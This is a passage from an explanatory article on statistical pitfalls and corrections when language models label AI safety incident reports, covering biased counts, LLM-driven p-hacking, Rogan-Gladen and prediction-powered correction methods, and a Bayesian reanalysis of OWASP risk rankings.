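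Changing models partway through a series can also create a false trend. If a stricter model replaces the old one in June, the reported share of malicious use will drop, and a reader may credit a law that took effect that month. Software that always calls a developer's latest model, as the MIT tracker's did in 2025, is prone to this problem. Relabeling the old reports with the new model fixes it, but not if the reports' writing style has changed too.

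Yang and Wang also tested how changing the model affects published findings. They had eight models relabel the texts from a study of Russian state television, in which human coders had found that broadcasts linked officials with good economic news more than with bad. Some models reproduced this result, but two produced the opposite. In a trial of a reading program, grades from all eight models, like those from human graders, showed that the program had improved children's essays, but the models' estimates of the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human grades.

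### When one model does every job

An analyst who uses the same model at every stage can also end up confirming the model's assumptions. Suppose a model reads a few hundred reports and proposes a taxonomy with a broadly defined category called "loss of human oversight." It then puts 20% of all reports in that category and, when asked to interpret the result, writes that weak oversight is a leading cause of AI incidents. Each step seems to support the last, but all three may come from the model's tendency to describe accidents in terms of oversight. Repeating the analysis with the same model would probably give the same result.

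Lambros and Wilson acknowledge a related problem in their own work, which they call "taxonomy-frame circularity". Their counts partly reflect which categories the models tend to choose. For example, a deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of their categories: misinformation, weaponized abuse, and attacks through images or video. Whichever category the models tend to choose for such videos will have a higher count, and the other two will have lower counts.

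They also tested whether a better classifier would change the ranking and concluded that it would not. But three of the four models in that test (versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek) had also produced the original incident labels. The answer key was not fully independent either, because a human reviewer labeled each incident blind but then saw the three models' votes before making a final decision. The test therefore provides little evidence about biases that these models share.

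The best way to avoid circular reasoning is to have experts label the incidents without seeing the model's labels, because their labels can contradict the model's. Asking a different model to interpret the results helps less, since models share many errors. Experts can also write the definitions before they see the model's proposals, and the analyst can record in advance which result would count against the expected explanation.

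### The "LLM hacking" study

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labeling errors produce false findings. The title refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives a significant result, but the paper's term also covers cases where honest researchers happen to choose a model or prompt that gives the wrong answer.

The researchers collected 37 labeling tasks from published social-science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, each with several prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. Whether one company has more malicious-use incidents than another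 is the same kind of question. The researchers ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion from the model labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on the human labels.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
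| Found the opposite difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. It was about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest, which is hardly better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o found a difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

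The risk was highest for borderline results. When the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05, the chance of a false positive approached 70%. Some of this risk is unavoidable, because a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.051 to 0.049, and a second team of human coders would probably change some verdicts too. Clear results were also at risk. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

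A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened for 70% of them.

Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between this risk and agreement among the human annotators. If that holds generally, high human agreement doesn't show that a category is safe to automate. However, they had removed texts that annotators disagreed on, and for most tasks with a published agreement figure, Krippendorff's alpha was exactly 1. With so little variation in human agreement, the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

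They also compared 21 remedies, all of which use some human labels. The remedies differed in how they chose texts for people to label, how they chose the model, and whether they used the human labels alone, mixed them with the model's labels, or used them to make a statistical correction.

Mixing human and model labels left a false-positive rate of 30% to 38%. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was about 10%. One correction method reached the intended 5% with the same number of human labels. But corrections made the estimates less certain, so researchers missed real differences more often than with mixing, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could help.

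Human labels alone would also give a good estimate in the example of 5,000 reports. Experts who labeled a random 1,000 of them would typically estimate the share of malicious use to within about 1.4 points of the true 5%, while the model's estimate is more than 4 points too high after it labels all 5,000. But rare categories would be harder to compare between groups, because the 1,000 reports would contain only about 50 cases of malicious use to divide among companies or years.

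The exact percentages may not apply to safety incidents today. The study tested 18 models on social-science texts such as tweets, manifestos and survey answers, and newer models have replaced all 18. The human labels also contain errors, although the researchers report that allowing for uncertainty in the human results left their estimates largely unchanged.

Studies from 2026 suggest that better models reduce some of the risk but not all of it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) used tasks with known answers to avoid relying on human judgment. In one task, 20 models classified 100 scientific reviews from 2020 as AI-generated or not, and the researchers assumed that none were. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counted a result as false if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated. Several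 older models reached that threshold, but none of the five newest did.

Yue and Vance's results are less reassuring. They drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and tested whether toxicity rose, fell or stayed flat with depth. Haiku 5.5's labels led to a different conclusion than the human labels did in 70% to 100% of the samples.

### Checks before publishing a finding

Before labeling the reports, the analyst should write down the categories, prompt, model, groups, dates and statistical test. This guards against p-hacking, but less well with a language model than with a new survey, because the analyst can run the model many times before registering the plan. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that the analyst settle the method on current models, register it, and run the final analysis on the next suitable model to come out. For the models they considered, the average wait would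 have been about two weeks.

They tested this on the reviews and on a set of food diaries, where the question was which of two days had fewer calories. When a prompt and settings produced a false finding on one model, they failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The diary result is weaker evidence than it seems, because only about a quarter of all diary results crossed the threshold for a false finding, so an unrelated second result would also have fallen short about three times in four. The plan filters out false findings that arise by chance, but not those caused by a bias that the next model shares.

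The analyst should repeat the whole analysis, including the final comparison, with several reasonable prompts and with models from different companies, and publish every result. If malicious use rises with one model and falls with another, the trend isn't ready to be reported as a finding. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence that the trend is real, because models can share a bias. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested were more likely to label a harmless comment toxic if it contained "you" several times. Instructions don't reliably remove such a bias. When Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, the false rise in toxicity got steeper.

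Experts should work blind and label reports from every year, company or sector in the comparison, because an overall error rate can hide differences between these groups. The most direct test uses only the reports that experts put outside the category. If the model puts more of these reports in the category in one year than in another, at least part of the trend is false.

In the two-year example, that test takes about 1,100 random reports from each year. A smaller check is to have experts label a random sample of the reports that the model put in the category, mixed with other reports. About 290 reports from the category in each year would give an 80% chance of detecting that precision had fallen from 49% to 37%. A fall in precision while the category grew would suggest that false positives had increased. This check can't detect a change in the number of cases the model misses, so experts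 also need to read some of the reports it left out.

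## Correcting estimates with a sample of expert labels

In the earlier example, a model labeled 9.25% of 5,000 reports as malicious use when the true share was 5%. An analyst can correct such a count by having experts label only a random sample of the reports and using those labels to estimate the model's average error. For a rare category, however, some corrections give a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone.

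### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how many people have a disease when the screening test makes mistakes. It takes the earlier equation for the reported share and solves it for the true share:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected estimate is 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%, which is the true rate. But analysts have to estimate both values, and a small error in the specificity would change this result substantially.

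| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 5.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 7.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 2.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.9% |

Misjudging sensitivity by ten percentage points changes the estimated share by less than one point, while misjudging specificity by two changes it by more than two. Specificity applies to the 4,750 reports outside the category, so each point represents about 48 reports, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of real cases. Sensitivity applies only to the 250 real cases, so each point represents two or three reports. The negative share in the last row is a warning, because no true share could produce a reported share of 9.25% with those error rates.

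*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of this fragility. In a study in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The specificity estimate came from another study, in which one of 32 people without HIV had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%.

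The problem gets worse as a category gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest runs daily to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of what it flags is acceptable. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the Rogan-Gladen formula once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the malicious-use example, the false-positive rate is more than half of the measured share.

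The error rates must also apply to the reports that the analyst is correcting. In the earlier two-year example, the reported share rose from 9.25% to 12.1% only because the model's specificity fell. Applying the first year's error rates to the second year gives a corrected share of 8.4%. This produces a false rise of 67%, compared with 31% in the uncorrected figures, so the outdated correction is worse than none. A larger sample from the first year would not help. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a study of AI evaluation, likewise notes that more calibration data narrows the interval but does not remove the assumption that the error rates carry over.

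### Three hundred expert labels

Suppose experts label a random 300 of the 5,000 reports, with these results:

| | Experts put it in | Experts keep it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model puts it in | 13 | 15 | 28 |
| Model keeps it out | 2 | 270 | 272 |
| Total | 15 | 285 | 300 |

The sample gives a sensitivity of 13/15 and a specificity of 270/285, and with these the Rogan-Gladen formula returns 4.9%. A more direct method skips the error rates:

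corrected share = model's overall share + average of (expert label − model label) in the sample

Each label counts as 1 if it puts the report in the category and 0 otherwise. In the sample, the model put 13 more reports in the category than the experts did, an excess of 4.3 percentage points. Subtracting this excess from 9.25% also gives 4.9%.

To find the standard error, note that the expert-minus-model difference is −1 for the 15 reports that the model wrongly added, +1 for the two that it missed, and 0 for the rest. The variance of these differences is 17/300 − (13/300)², or 0.0548. The model's share in the 4,700 unsampled reports has some sampling error too, if we treat the database as a sample of a longer stream of incidents. Its variance per report is 0.0925 × 0.9075, or 0.0839. Together,

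standard error = √(0.0548 / 300 + 0.0839 / 4,700) = 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points. The expert labels alone give an estimate of 15/300, or 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 300), or 1.3 points. Adding 4,700 model labels has therefore made the estimate slightly less precise. The model and the experts disagree on 17 reports in the sample, and the experts put only 15 in the category, so the correction is noisier than the count it was supposed to improve.

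The same model would be much more useful for a common category. If half of all reports belonged in it, an estimate from 300 expert labels alone would have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the corrected estimate.

For the rare category, the solution is to give the model's labels less weight:

corrected share = experts' share in the sample + w × (model's share in the other reports − model's share in the sample)

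Setting the weight, w, to 1 gives essentially the previous method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model's labels. A weight in between uses those labels to check whether the sample is typical. If the sample had contained 40 reports that the model labels as malicious use, instead of the expected 28, it would probably also have contained more real cases than usual, so the formula would lower the share found by the experts.

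The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of labels move together:

w = covariance of expert and model labels / ((1 + n/N) × variance of model labels)

where n is the number of reports that experts labeled and N is the number they did not. The covariance is 13/300 − (15/300) × (28/300), or 0.0387, so w is 0.0387 / (1.064 × 0.0839), or 0.43. The standard error falls to 1.0 point, which experts working alone could reach only by labeling about 460 reports.

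| Method | Estimated share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 9.25% | 0.4 points, ignoring labeling error |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.9% | 1.7 points |
| Expert labels alone | 5.0% | 1.3 points |
| Correction with full weight | 4.9% | 1.4 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 5.0% | 1.0 point |

About four fifths of the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate comes from uncertainty about specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, this estimate always has a higher variance than the full-weight correction, as it does in this example. The paper also proves that, for yes-or-no labels, the best-weighted version of that correction is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The Rogan-Gladen formula is still useful when an analyst has error rates from another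 source but no expert labels from the database itself, provided those rates also hold for the new reports.

Even the best estimate has a 95% interval from about 3% to 7%. That rules out the model's 9.25%, but it is too wide to detect a rise in malicious use from 4% to 6%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction with full weight is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for research that relies on machine-learning predictions. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages and called it the "difference estimator". The paper extends it to medians, other percentiles and regression coefficients. In each case, the analyst calculates the result from the model's labels, uses the expert-labeled sample to estimate how much the model's errors shift that result, and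 removes the shift.

The method does not require an accurate model, because a bad one widens the interval without biasing the estimate. It does require the reports with expert labels to come from the same population as those without, which a simple random sample from the database guarantees. The model and its prompt must also be developed without using the expert-labeled sample. If an analyst revises the prompt until the model does well on the 300 reports, its errors on them will be smaller than its errors on other reports, and the correction will be too small.

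One way to avoid this is to set some expert labels aside for revising the prompt or training the model, which leaves fewer for the correction. For models that the analyst trains, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead uses the same expert labels for both training and correction. Its intervals were consistently narrower than those from setting a fraction of the labels aside.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) added the weight w, which it calls power tuning. It shows that, in large samples, the estimate with the best weight is at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone. In its simulations with 10,000 unlabeled cases, the method relied almost entirely on the predictions when they were accurate and almost entirely on the true labels when the predictions were very noisy. The gain over both simpler methods was largest between these extremes, where the malicious-use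 example falls.

### Design-based supervised learning

A simple random sample is often wasteful for incident reports, because most of the experts' time goes to reports that plainly fall outside the category. Design-based supervised learning allows unequal sampling. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give every report a corrected label:

corrected label = predicted label + (expert label − predicted label) / sampling probability

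The second term applies only to reports that experts labeled. For the others, the corrected label is just the prediction. In the malicious-use example, each report had a sampling probability of 300/5,000, or 0.06. If we use the model's labels as the predictions, a sampled report that the model wrongly labeled as malicious use gets a corrected label of 1 − 1/0.06, or −15.7, and one that it missed gets 1/0.06, or 16.7. These values aren't meaningful for individual reports, but each sampled report represents about 17 in the database, and the average of all 5,000 corrected labels is again 4.9%.

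In the full method, a second statistical model is fitted to the expert labels and predicts each report's label from the language model's label. It can also use other information, such as the source of the report. The analyst splits the reports into groups and predicts each group's labels using a model fitted to the expert labels in the other groups, so that a report's own expert label doesn't affect its prediction. The analyst can then use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether malicious use differs between two companies after accounting for the type of source.

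The correction assumes that the analyst knows each report's probability of selection for expert labeling and that none is zero. The probabilities can differ, so experts can read every report that the model labels as malicious use and only one in 20 of the others, as in stratified sampling. Sending experts only the reports on which two models disagree would violate this assumption, because reports on which the models agree would have no chance of selection.

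Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, they used 100 expert labels and an older language model, Flan-UL2, to estimate the share of texts in each category. The benefit depends on the model, as two of the datasets show.

| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Bias of the model's uncorrected share | 9.0 points | 34.8 points |
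| 95% intervals containing the true share, uncorrected | 0.6% | 0% |
| 95% intervals containing the true share, corrected | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Typical error with 100 expert labels alone | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical error after correction | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |

The correction removed the bias in both cases. But compared with using the 100 expert labels alone, it reduced the typical error by only 14% for misinformation and hardly at all for toxicity. A more accurate model would help more. In another test, which classified US congressional bills by topic, the reduction in error rose from 14% to 31% when the researchers gave GPT-3 five examples in its prompt.

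Egami and colleagues designed the method for a collection that is complete before sampling begins. An incident database keeps growing, so its maintainers need to have experts label a random sample from each new batch of reports. Otherwise, they assume that the model makes the same errors on new reports as on old ones.

### Confidence-driven inference

If the model's confidence indicates which of its labels are doubtful, experts can concentrate on those. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduced confidence-driven inference, in which the language model labels each text and then estimates the probability that its label is right. Once experts have labeled some texts, a second model learns from their labels how the stated confidence relates to actual errors. Texts with a higher predicted error are then more likely to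 be selected for expert labeling. The final estimate divides each expert correction by the text's probability of selection, as design-based supervised learning does, and also uses a weight like the one in *PPI++*.

Gligorić and colleagues tested this method on five questions about politeness, news headlines on global warming, and political bias, using labels from GPT-4o. With 500 human labels, it gave estimates as precise as human labels alone would have given with a sample 30% to 319% larger. A full-weight correction with simple random sampling did much worse, with precision equivalent to anything from a 17% smaller sample to a 61% larger one. The losses were in the two politeness tasks, where the model's labels added more noise than information, as in the malicious-use example.

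Agreement was also a poor guide to the accuracy of the final result for the headlines. The model's kappa with the human labels was 0.57, the highest of the three subjects, but its uncorrected labels led to the wrong conclusion about whether words such as "expert" and "proven" were more common in headlines that treated global warming as a serious concern. None of the intervals based on those labels alone contained the correct value.

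This method also requires each report to have a known, nonzero probability of selection, and the reports must represent the population of interest. The experts must label every report selected. If they skip the hardest ones, the actual probabilities no longer match those in the formula.

In large samples, the weight ensures that using the model's labels is no worse than ignoring them for the same sample of texts, but the sample itself may be poorly chosen. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated confidence could make the estimate less precise than one from an ordinary random sample of human labels. This is a particular risk for rare categories. If the model confidently misses some cases of malicious use, experts will seldom read those reports, and each one they do find will count very heavily in the estimate. Setting a minimum selection probability reduces this problem.

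Both this method and design-based supervised learning are subject to the trade-off that Baumann and colleagues found between false positives and missed effects.

### A Bayesian model of security incidents

A Bayesian measurement-error model gives each unknown error rate a probability distribution instead of a single value. It starts from a prior, which describes which values are plausible before experts check any labels, and updates it with what they find. The model then gives a distribution for the true count that reflects uncertainty in both the error rates and the data.

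Lambros and Wilson used such a model when they compared incident data with a ranking by practitioners. About 29 practitioners had ranked 20 candidate risks for the 2026 Top 10 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Three language models labeled the 6,639 incidents and could also mark an incident as "out of scope".

One reviewer, the project's author, labeled 1,200 of the incidents blind, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The blind labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels differed on only 553 incidents, or 46%. If the 75% covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' label at least 347 times after seeing it. Some of those changes may have corrected oversights, but anchoring could also explain them. They also raise the measured quality of the models' labels.

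The study's correction works on counts. In simplified form,

true count = labeled count × precision / recall

In the malicious-use example, the corrected estimate is 463 × 0.486 / 0.90, or 250. Some of the OWASP precision estimates were based on very few checks. For one category, Lambros and Wilson had only one check, so the 90% interval for its precision ran from 3% to 78%.

They drew 16,000 sets of plausible values from the model and ranked the categories in each. Most categories had a 90% interval spanning ten or more of the 20 positions. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a language model reads, came first in the practitioners' ranking but had a median rank of 12 in the incident data, with an interval from 4 to 18. Weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data can't show whether the incidents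 support or contradict the practitioners' ranking. A chart of raw counts would not have shown this uncertainty. In its own ranking, the working group sensibly gave the incidents only a quarter of the weight and the practitioners' votes the rest.

The intervals still depend on the priors, some of which strongly affect the estimates. Lambros and Wilson assumed a precision for the news summaries. They also had no direct measurement of recall on the summaries for 16 of the 20 categories, so they assumed a value of roughly 1%. They call this conservative, but dividing a count by 0.01 multiplies it by 100. They should have shown how the ranking changes with a recall of 10% or 50%.

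Their explanation of low precision also contradicts their model. They write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of the count is noise. But if only 13 of 100 labels are right, correcting for precision lowers the count to 13. The corrected count exceeds the original only if recall is lower than precision. With 13% precision and 50% recall, for example, 100 labels become 26 incidents. They also describe the correction for categories below 50% precision as larger than the original count, which is impossible for a downward correction because a count can't fall below zero. This may be a mistake in the prose and not in the calculation, which others can check in the published code.

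The descriptions of the labels are also inconsistent. In one passage, the models' consensus puts 2,394 incidents out of scope. In another, the classifier never uses the out-of-scope option and assigns a category even to the roughly 38% of reviewed incidents that belong in none. The two passages may refer to different stages of the work, but readers can't tell which labels produced the counts.

A test of whether a better classifier would change the ranking compared four models with the original labels on balanced accuracy, which averages recall across categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The original labels scored 0.863, and the models scored between 0.691 and 0.744. The original ranking correlated at 0.918 with the ranking from the reviewer's final labels.

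This support is weaker than it appears because the models overlap and the reviewer saw their votes. All four models also date from 2024 or 2025. Anyone can repeat the test with the blind labels, which are in the published data. In a small outside check, the researchers classified 46 incidents that another OWASP team had collected and labeled, and they reproduced only 26% of that team's labels.

### What correction cannot fix

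All these methods correct the model's count toward what the experts would have found, which may itself be wrong. If the true share of malicious-use cases is 5% but experts overlook a fifth of them because the reports mention them only indirectly, the estimate will be around 4%. More labels from the same experts will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Egami and colleagues and Gligorić and colleagues list errors in the human labels as a limitation of their methods.

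A formula also can't fix a sample that someone chose by hand. If experts label the reports they find most interesting, nobody knows the selection probabilities, and the model's error rate on those reports may be quite different from its error rate on the rest. Weighting by source or year can help if those are the only differences that matter, but nobody can tell from the sample whether they are.

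Finally, a corrected share describes the reports in the database, which may differ from the incidents that occurred. If journalists are twice as likely to cover malicious use as any other kind of incident, and malicious use truly accounts for 5% of reports, it accounts for only about 2.6% of incidents. Pinterest avoids this problem by sampling from its log of everything that users viewed, and Dobi and colleagues found that the resulting estimates were only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports. No one has a similar log of AI failures or medical errors, so researchers cannot sample the incidents that nobody reported.
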